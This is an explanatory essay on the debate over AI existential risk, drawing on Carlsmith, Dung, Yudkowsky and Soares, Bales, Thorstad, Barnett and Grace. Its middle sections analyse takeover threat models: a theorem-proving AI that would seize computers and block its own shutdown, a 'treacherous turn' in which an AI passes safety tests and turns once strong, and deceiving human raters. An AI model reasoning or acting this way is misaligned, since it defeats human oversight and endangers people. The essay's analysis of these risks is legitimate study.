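# Is advanced AI an existential threat? The case for catastrophe and the case for a gradual, peaceful transition

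## What do people mean when they call AI an existential threat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. To call it an existential threat is to claim that some future form of it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Researchers have argued over this claim since the 2000s. They disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and what it would look like. Some describe a machine that kills everybody, others a dictator whose AI does whatever he tells it, and others an economy in which people gradually become unnecessary.

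### The 2023 statement and its critics

By the spring of 2023 the dispute had reached newspapers and governments. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The journalist Kevin Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 people had signed. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. An open letter that March calling for a six-month pause on the largest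 AI models had drawn more than 1,000 signatures, but Roose noted that few came from the leading AI companies.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the sentence was deliberately short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. The approach worked, but readers can't learn from the sentence how AI would cause extinction, when it would happen, or who would be at fault.

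Some critics attacked the motive behind the statement. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a "media stunt" in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*. She thought it made the companies' products look more powerful than they were and drew attention away from harms already under way. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* collects similar complaints from that summer and disputes them. *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter in a newsletter, was friendlier to the signatories but just as skeptical.

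People's motives are very weak evidence of who is right about AI risk. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that it is too glib to explain either side's views by self-interest. Many worried researchers have given up fortunes to work on safety, and sceptics who hope to get rich from AI have an even stronger interest in staying alive.

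Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a better objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They added that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, they should put more urgent harms first. The point about rogue humans has held up better than the one about urgency, which depends on a guess about timing made six months after ChatGPT launched.

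### Some terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. "Existential" adds the condition that the harm is permanent. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. On the definition above, an existential catastrophe could happen without any deaths, for example if everyone lived in comfort but no human ever again influenced an important decision. In practice, writers blur the two terms. Nielsen explicitly uses "xrisk" for both, arguing that a catastrophe might set off wars or collapses that end in extinction.

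Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the abilities of existing systems as "jagged" because they match specialists on hard exams but fail at some basic tasks. An AI could therefore be far better than any human programmer long before it was superintelligent, and its programming ability alone might bring some of the dangers.

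Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Having aims need not involve feelings or an inner life. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats a system as goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal. A philosophical objection that goes back to John Haugeland holds that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", and that software without a body or a social life cannot. Bales gives the objection some weight but doubts that the danger depends on it. A chess program, for example, can capture an opponent's queen without caring about winning.

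Loss of control is a broader idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas.

### How developers train a language model

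Arguments about what AIs will aim at often refer to how developers make them. Most leading systems have a language model at their core. This is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and have it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. A network that can finish "she took penicillin for her…" with "infection" has learned a little English and a little medicine without a programmer writing down either. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of human writing, decent or vile. Post-training then turns it into something useful, largely through reinforcement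 learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main varieties, in which developers reward either answers that human judges prefer or answers that they can verify as correct, as in mathematics and computer code.

Nobody writes the system's aims into it during this process. Developers reward behaviour and have to infer what lies behind it. Learning to predict human text pulls a model towards human ways of talking and reasoning, which optimists tend to find reassuring. Pessimists tend to focus on reinforcement, which pulls the model towards whatever earns reward, including tricks the developers never thought of. The stakes rise when developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that lets it browse the web, run programs and work through long tasks with much less supervision.

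### AI gaining power and people losing it

An AI takeover usually means that AI systems seize control of society by force or deception, against people's will. After arguing that AIs could gain vast power, many writers on the subject go straight to what humanity would suffer. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this skips a step.

Bales separates two meanings of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which money and technology provide. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients who get well, so nobody has to lose. Power-over can also be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its good. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and in that case one party's gain is always another's loss. The usual reasons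 for expecting AIs to seek power (that money and resources help with almost any goal) are reasons to expect them to seek power-to. Arguing that people will lose power because AIs will gain it, and power comes at someone's expense, therefore confuses the two meanings.

So an argument for takeover has to show how one turns into the other and specify what people would lose. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, where humanity has no influence over the direction of civilisation. Disenfranchisement can happen without the other two. For example, people could keep the Earth and live well on it, under nobody's orders, while AIs settle and run the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would then have no say in nearly all of what civilisation does. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

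The danger from an AI depends a lot on how limited its goals are. A trading system whose goal is to give advice on one share within the next minute has little use for the world's resources. But a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, could use all of them, and might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales accepts that if some AIs have such unlimited goals and abilities far beyond ours, the case for expecting them to disempower humans is fairly strong. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AIs will not seek power insatiably.

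### Violent and peaceful takeover

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, objects to the word "takeover". He points out that people use it for a violent AI revolution, but that it applies equally well to a world in which AIs gain legal rights, do good work and get hired to run things. He condemns violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force. But he thinks peaceful disempowerment, in which people willingly hand over power through legal and economic processes, would probably be good, or at least not bad.

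The distinction is useful, but it is less clear than it looks. When critics asked Barnett about AIs that lawfully buy up farmland until people cannot feed themselves, he agreed that mass destitution would be bad no matter who caused it or how. But he doesn't expect it, because he thinks automation will create enough wealth to provide for everyone easily. His confidence in a peaceful handover therefore depends on an economic forecast as well as a moral principle about force.

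The two kinds of disempowerment can also happen in sequence, with the peaceful kind making the dangerous kind possible. In 2023 Barnett sketched a way AI might go wrong that follows this pattern. People retire because their labour has lost its value, and they keep their titles but cede the real power to AIs. The AIs' values then drift until they stop listening to people, which leads to disempowerment or extinction. Barnett has since said that this remains his best guess about how things could go badly, and that his mistake was to use "disempowerment" without saying which kind he meant.

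Different definitions of existential risk can reflect a disagreement about values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a definition that Bales quotes, ties existential risk to the future of intelligent life that originates on Earth, which might well include AIs. A thriving civilisation of AIs can count as a success under his definition, though someone who asks whether *humanity* still shapes its own future may consider it a catastrophe.

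### Four questions that people run together

**Will AIs have harmful aims?** This question, about misalignment, is only part of the dispute, though many people treat it as the whole. An AI with strange aims may be too weak to do much damage, or may gain more by bargaining than by fighting. A murderer could also use an AI that has no aims of its own.

Writers who call AI an existential threat disagree about how fast change will come. People may get many chances to learn from their mistakes if AI takes decades to go from useful to overwhelming, but none if it takes months. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) divides the literature roughly along this line. It places Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith among the writers who describe a rapid seizure of control, while a newer group describes slow erosion. This newer group sees danger even in gradual change.

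**Would AIs use force?** Even a powerful AI whose aims conflict with ours might choose to bargain with people rather than attack them, because war uses up resources and the attacker can lose. People dispute whether this holds when one side is vastly more capable, and this is where Barnett disagrees with those who share his view of how powerful AI will become.

**Does the greater danger come from AIs or from the people who use them?** Nielsen thinks the focus on rogue machines has damaged the debate, because people who find a machine rebellion implausible then dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, such as the ability to design a lethal virus, whether a person or an out-of-control machine uses it.

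Nielsen compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different simple models. Better models took decades to develop. He says that researchers still have only toy models of superintelligence, and that sincere experts disagree about how much to trust them.

### Where the main parties stand

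Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims nobody chose and would kill everyone. They don't expect it to act out of malice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, in a line Bales quotes, that people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". On this view, it hardly matters whether good or bad people build the machine, since neither would control it.

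The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the reply to the 2023 statement, and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread into products, firms and habits. They think this leaves people time to find and fix faults. They worry more about accidents, misuse and the concentration of power in human hands than about machines rebelling.

Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize expect AIs to end up doing nearly all work. They do not assume that those AIs will share human aims exactly, but they deny that this leads to violence. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that legal rights would give AIs a reason to avoid rebellion and theft. He also wants faster progress because he believes the resulting medicine could save billions of lives. Mechanize has money at stake. It sells training environments, the practice tasks for reinforcement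 learning, to leading AI companies, according to AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with its chief of staff.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes seriously the risk of human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or the world. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, but with enough capable and obedient AI they would need far fewer. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, because it comes from AI that does what it is told.

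*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, and that human influence could decline as AI takes over that work. This could happen without a dictator, and even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, and they do not think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent it. Their account resembles the early steps of Barnett's 2023 sketch, in which people give up their power without a fight. Barnett, who expects those people to be rich, sees little to regret in that.

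## What is the argument that advanced AI would end in catastrophe?

The philosopher Leonard Dung has written one of the most explicit versions of the case. He concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely by killing everyone. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Leong shared the abstract of Dung's paper of the same name on an online forum, where Dung and Barnett then argued over it. Dung has four main premises, all about the period up to 2100:

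1. People will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If people can build it, somebody will.
3. Some of that AI will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The conclusion therefore follows almost automatically from the premises, but the claim about what people can build also implicitly assumes that they could not fight back successfully.

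### Why somebody might build a dangerous AI

Dung argues that humans dominate other mammals because we think better than they do, so an AI that beat us at science, strategy, hacking and persuasion could probably dominate us. He doesn't think the AI would need to be superintelligent, because software has other advantages. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone who can train such an AI can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, which never tire and can share information almost instantly. On timing, he relies on how language models have improved as developers made them larger, and cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100.

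Barnett replied that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. A gun gives its owner little power where everyone else has one, and being very clever may not help an AI much in a world full of clever AIs. This is a good objection to scenarios in which one AI leaps ahead of everything else. It is weaker if most of the AIs are misaligned, because they could dominate humans as a group, just as humans dominate chimpanzees without any one person ruling the world.

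Dung thinks that profit and military rivalry would lead somebody to build such an AI. He also expects computing to get cheaper and methods to leak, so a ban would have to cover more and more companies, states and eventually small groups. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict because they require large, visible projects and do little for economic growth. Somebody could build a dangerous AI without wanting to, simply by underestimating the danger.

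The claim about misalignment rests on two difficulties. Developers have to specify what they want, which is hard because people care about so many things, and then make the system pursue it in situations that never came up in training. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields for protection, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters. More intelligence would not necessarily fix this problem. A more capable version of a program built to lose at chess would be better at losing, but it still wouldn't try to win.

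Barnett thinks language models have already weakened this premise, because GPT-4 usually does what its users mean. Dung answers that an AI can understand human values without sharing them, and that a more powerful system might learn to win approval by deceiving the people who rate it. He adds that many developers may eventually build such systems, and a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

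### Why odd aims might lead to conflict

Most of the strange aims an AI might have involve no wish to hurt anyone. Those who still expect trouble usually cite instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as money, computing power and survival, help with almost any final aim. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that aims to prove mathematical theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers.

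Consider an example with invented numbers, in which an AI cares only about how many theorems it proves. If it works quietly for its owners, it will prove 1,000 before they replace it. If it seizes the world's computers and stops anyone from switching it off, it will prove 1,000,000. If it tries and fails, its owners will shut it down at once and it will prove none. An attempt with probability *p* of success yields 1,000,000 × *p* theorems on average, which is more than 1,000 whenever *p* is above 0.1%. So the AI has reason to attempt a takeover even at very poor odds, although nobody gave it the goal of gaining power.

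The result depends on what the AI can get peacefully. If its owners let it run long enough to prove 500,000 theorems, an attack is worthwhile only if its odds of success are better than even. The result also depends on the AI caring only about proving theorems. If it considered disempowering humanity worse than losing a million theorems, an attack would not be worthwhile at any odds.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that defenders of the argument have not dealt with this last possibility. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument therefore has to show that many AIs would pursue power all the way to a permanent catastrophe, not just that power would be useful to them, and Thorstad finds no good argument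 for that. He thinks the theorems by Alexander Turner and others, which aim to show that most reward functions favour keeping one's options open, don't provide one either.

Bales and colleagues discuss a related worry. Developers' intentions and training data will constrain which aims AIs actually end up with, so the argument may need to show that power would help with those aims, rather than with most possible aims.

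Barnett raised a similar objection against Dung, arguing that powerful countries and groups rarely try to take over the world, even though their aims differ from everyone else's. Dung replied that a single, coordinated agent with enough power and no concern at all for people would plausibly try. If the agent is less coordinated or cares about people a little, he finds the outcome hard to predict.

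That is a large concession, because an AI can be misaligned in very minor ways. Thorstad gives the example of a misaligned AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which nobody would expect to conquer the world. An AI that attacks humanity has to be close to indifferent to people, and the difficulty of getting an AI's aims exactly right does not show that anyone will build an AI that indifferent.

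### The treacherous turn

The theorem-proving AI would not attack while its chance of success was below 0.1%, because it would do better by proving theorems and causing no trouble. Writers use the term "treacherous turn" for this pattern, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why testing might not reveal a power-seeking AI. A capable system with long-term aims would understand what its testers were looking for, and it would have a reason to pass, since release would give it more influence. It might then behave well for years, until some crisis improved its chances of gaining power. Penalising it for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect.

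If this is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. Suppose a developer thinks a new AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or treacherous, and that a trustworthy AI passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a treacherous AI is too clumsy to hide its aims and passes only 10% of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence that the AI is trustworthy from 50% to 91%. But if a treacherous AI can recognise the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass should raise it only to 50.3%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how developers could learn a lot from testing weak systems and almost nothing from giving strong ones the same test.

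Thorstad ran a small test on GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of how a far more capable successor would act.

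The possibility of a treacherous turn makes the argument harder to test, but evidence can still count against it. If advanced systems are going to deceive people, weaker ones should make clumsy attempts first, and Carlsmith expects people to catch them. He calls these incidents warning shots. If researchers looked hard for them in systems that understood their situation and found none, that would count against the argument. But once such incidents stop, it is hard to tell whether developers have fixed the problem or the systems have become better at hiding it.

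Carlsmith also considers successful pretence "a fairly specific behavior". The AI has to care about what happens after its current task, gain enough from release, and fool people who are watching for such pretence. He is unsure how common that would be.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares add

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go further than any of this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that a superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone, and they say they are not exaggerating.

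Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how little developers understand about the AI they make. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares training to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without knowing anything about DNA. Developers can't read the finished system's aims from its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares think, partly by analogy with evolution, that its drives would be only loosely related to the behaviour that developers rewarded. They consider it highly unlikely that training would produce one of the very few possible drives that human flourishing would satisfy best.

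On this account, people would die as a side effect. Most humans have nothing against orangutans, but we destroy their forests because we want the land. A superintelligence might treat the Earth the same way. It would also have little reason to keep people as workers or trading partners, because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem" (*Resources for Chapter 5*, the book's online supplement). According to Carlsmith, an AI with no use for our land or atoms might still attack people because they could interfere with its plans.

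Some people would accept human extinction if our successors were wiser than us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that their values extend to other minds, and that they would call the outcome a tragedy because they don't expect AIs to fulfil those values.

They are just as confident that the AI would win. It could begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for it, then break into the computers that run infrastructure, and later control robots of its own. They call the details a "hard call" but the outcome an "easy call", just as we can predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat any human without being able to predict its moves. They think even an AI as capable as a moderately brilliant person would defeat us, because it could work faster and copy itself.

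The chess comparison assumes too much, because chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with no army or factories unless people gave it some. Stockfish would lose to a decent amateur if it began without its queen and rooks. Carlsmith notes that outperforming the best individuals does not mean outperforming the best organisations equipped with the best technology, which may include trustworthy AI. Building chip factories and running laboratory experiments also takes time, however clever the planner is. These limits don't show that people would beat a true superintelligence, but they make the outcome less of an "easy call" if the AI is merely brilliant. Near-certainty about extinction requires near-certainty about both the AI's aims and the outcome of a conflict.

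### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated probabilities for the steps of a similar argument. His estimates cover the years up to 2070 and concern AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans while understanding what power over people would do for them. Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have happened. The last column gives the overall probability if that step were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

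| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
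| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith gave 40% to the step about safe versions because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gave 40% to total disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. People might respond to disasters on that scale with recalls, laws or international bans. He still worried that competition would push careful developers to copy reckless ones, and that governments might respond to warnings as slowly as they have to climate change.

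Halving any one of the six factors halves the total, to about 2.6%. Only the two factors at 40% can double without passing 100%. Doubling one gives about 10%, and doubling both gives about 21%. A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith about how hard alignment is, or about whether society would recover from early failures, can therefore reach a very different total. When he used his own lowest and highest plausible numbers for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

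In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the separate steps. Faster progress in AI could hardly explain the change by itself, because even if it were certain that such systems would be possible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, his earlier numbers for the other steps would multiply to only 9.9%. He had probably also become more pessimistic about one of the later steps.

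### Does splitting the argument into steps make the risk look too small?

In principle, multiplying the probabilities works for any number of steps, as long as each one is estimated correctly on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. But people are bad at making that assumption, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careless or careful, and that each of two safeguards has a 90% chance of failing in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Averaged over both worlds, each safeguard fails half the time, so a hasty forecaster multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. The true chance that both fail is 41%, because if one fails, the world is more likely to be careless and the other safeguard is more likely to fail too. Carlsmith's steps are probably related in a similar way. For example, if alignment turns out to be hard, people are also less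 likely to be able to repair the damage later.

Splitting a forecast into many steps can also skew it when forecasters avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 95% and splits a catastrophe into twenty steps can't give it more than a 36% chance, whatever the evidence. The same habit can exaggerate the danger if the forecaster splits a safe outcome into steps instead. A 95% chance of aligning each of twenty powerful systems leaves only a 36% chance of aligning them all.

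Carlsmith's total also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve all six of his steps, such as one caused by systems that people released by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for these. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he was already used to his six-step answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

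A commenter in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's work, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too high. Part of that 95% is the chance that the technology doesn't arrive by 2070. But even assuming that it does arrive and that people have strong incentives to build it, Carlsmith's original numbers imply about 90% confidence that no such disaster will happen. That is a lot of confidence in institutions and safety methods that did not yet exist, so his first estimate was probably biased downwards. The right number could still be far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. For six equally likely steps to give a total of 95%, each would need a probability of about 99%.

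Carlsmith and his critics disagree most about a few steps. One is whether training will produce AIs that care too little about people, which is a much stronger claim than saying their aims will be imperfect. Another is whether such AIs would gain more from force than from working and trading. A third is whether costly failures would lead to permanent disempowerment, which depends on whether people notice and correct the failures in time, and therefore on how fast AI improves. None of Carlsmith's estimates include the risk that people use obedient AI to seize power.

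## Would AI systems end up with goals that conflict with ours?

The argument for catastrophe requires AIs that are nearly indifferent to people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ordinary training would produce such AIs, citing an analogy to evolution and the many different aims an AI could have.

### Evolution and ice cream

Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, but it did not make leaving descendants the only human goal. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sugar and fat, which in their surroundings usually came with calories they needed. Once people had freezers and factories, they made ice cream, and later sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would have struggled to predict either product.

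Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Gradient descent strengthens whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, so the AI's drives may match its developers' wishes during training but differ from them when the AI has more power and options. They call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

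Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accept that evolution and gradient descent both make many small adjustments towards some objective, but they think the two have little else in common. Selection acts on genes, and a genome holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Evolution can therefore shape a person's motives only indirectly, by building a brain that then learns for itself. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network, and the weights determine how the network behaves.

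For this reason Barnett and colleagues compare training to a human upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. Quintin Pope had already argued, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that the way human values form is fairly similar to the way neural networks learn. He put the chance of doom at around 5%.

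Both sides have a stake in the answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, whose long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. Barnett acknowledges that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but says he formed them before he had any plan to start an AI company. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, wants to persuade major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It might struggle to raise money if its leaders announced that the danger was small. Yudkowsky replies that he has already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice, and that a donor gave him savings partly so he would feel free to change his mind again.

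A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that developers choose a measure of error and a rule for updating the weights, both simple enough to fit easily into DNA. An algorithm then sets the individual weights, much as a genome builds a brain that then learns. Being able to change every weight gives developers little control if they don't know what any particular weight should be.

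This objection leaves out the training data, which developers also choose. They usually train a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then on examples of good answers, which together contain more information than any genome could hold. If a model behaves badly in some situation, developers can add examples of it and train the model again, whereas evolution could not prepare Stone Age people for modern inventions such as freezers. But developers have the same difficulty with one very important situation, because they can't safely give a model real power over humanity and then penalise it for abusing that power.

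The comparison with upbringing has weaknesses too. Children are born with social instincts, while a neural network starts with random weights. A society can also teach people to condemn something without stopping them from doing it. Medieval Christians learned that lending at interest was a sin, but merchants still found ways to charge interest.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia asks why anyone would declare alignment hopeless on the basis of evolution when they could study in detail how machine learning works. Evolution proves that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. But it is a single example, so we can't infer from it how often a different process would do the same.

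### Counting the possible aims

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's good behavior in every test weak evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. They argue that many different aims could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of them would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them as hard as it could. Critics call this a counting argument, because it bases the probability of a bad outcome on the number of bad possibilities.

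Some invented numbers show what that move assumes. Suppose a million possible aims would all produce the same friendly behaviour, and only ten of them are safe. If training is equally likely to produce any of the million, the chance of a safe aim is 0.001%. If each safe aim is a thousand times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance is about 1%, and if each is a million times as likely, it is about 91%. In general, if there are *s* safe aims and *u* unsafe ones, and each safe aim is *w* times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance of a safe aim is *sw* / (*sw* + *u*). We can find *s* and *u* by counting aims, but not *w*.

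Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to one creationists use. They count the possible proteins, observe that almost none do anything useful, and conclude that useful proteins could not have arisen by chance. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling each one from scratch. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike.

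Gyges thinks Yudkowsky makes the same mistake when he stresses how many minds are possible. Even if a trillion bits are enough to specify each one, there are up to 2 to the trillionth power of them. A large neural network picked at random would be untrained and would output noise or nothing. Developers start from human data and earlier models, both of which make some results far more likely than others.

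Language models are good evidence for Gyges's view. Almost every possible setting of a network's weights produces gibberish, yet training reliably finds settings that produce grammatical English. Defenders of the counting argument can answer that training checks grammar directly but can't directly check for a hidden aim that produces the same behaviour as a good one. Gyges's objection is therefore strong for anything training can test, but weaker for what a model would do with power it has never had.

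In those untested situations, a lot depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Optimists expect human data to favour recognisably human aims, which would make *w* large. Neither side can yet quantify it. Gyges also concedes that careless developers could end up with a dangerous AI, for example by moving much further beyond existing systems than they realised.

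Barnett and colleagues apply the counting argument to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could be generous, or he could be planning to poison everyone. Most of the conceivable goals that involve sharing cookies may not be generous, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is probably a murderer. They argue that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot, and that the same is true of AIs that seem friendly.

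The example shows that counting motives is a bad way to judge people. But the cookies are little evidence of good intentions, since a poisoner would bring them too. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, including that hardly any of them poison their colleagues. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could kill everyone and get away with it. Experience with weaker AIs helps only if stronger ones will have similar aims, which is what the two sides disagree about.

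The example would be more like AI training if the company had fired everybody who didn't bring cookies. You could then infer almost nothing about the remaining employees' generosity from their cookies. You still wouldn't suspect poison, because they probably just want to keep their jobs. An AI could likewise be friendly for reasons other than kindness without wanting to hurt anyone. To conclude that an ulterior motive would lead to human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to assume that the AI would pursue its aim without limit.

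### Katja Grace's objections

Katja Grace questions that assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. She points out that people use "goal-directed" to mean several things. The dangerous kind of system is a utility maximiser, which scores every outcome and always takes the action with the best expected score. One example is the theorem-proving AI that would attempt a takeover even at very poor odds.

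No physical system can work out the best action every time, so real systems can only approximate maximisers. Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that promote some objective without acting much like maximisers. She imagines one made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do so, such as locking the family out. She argues that if maximisers are as hard to control as pessimists believe, customers have a reason to prefer something weaker. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

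Some theorists expect AIs to turn themselves into maximisers, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace doubts that this would always work. For example, an AI might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they would stay circular if the AI tried to fix them by valuing oranges and pears equally.

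A reader of Grace's essay replied that competition would favour more single-minded systems, since an AI that aims to accumulate money should earn more than one that behaves like a human investor. Grace also suggested that most demand might be for systems that turn one kind of text or image into another, without trying to change anything in the world. Developers have since put a lot of effort into agents that plan and carry out long tasks. This makes her suggestion less plausible, but an agent can finish a long task without aiming to control everything.

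Grace also denies that an AI's values would have to match ours exactly. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range. A future shaped by an AI within that range might be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by other people's values. The important questions are then how far training misses its target and how large a miss we could tolerate. She thinks the miss could be very small, and that more data would shrink it further. Her main exception is an AI that only pretends to have the right values, because its real values could be almost anything.

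Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. Without our dislike of boredom, for example, an AI might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But neural networks that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

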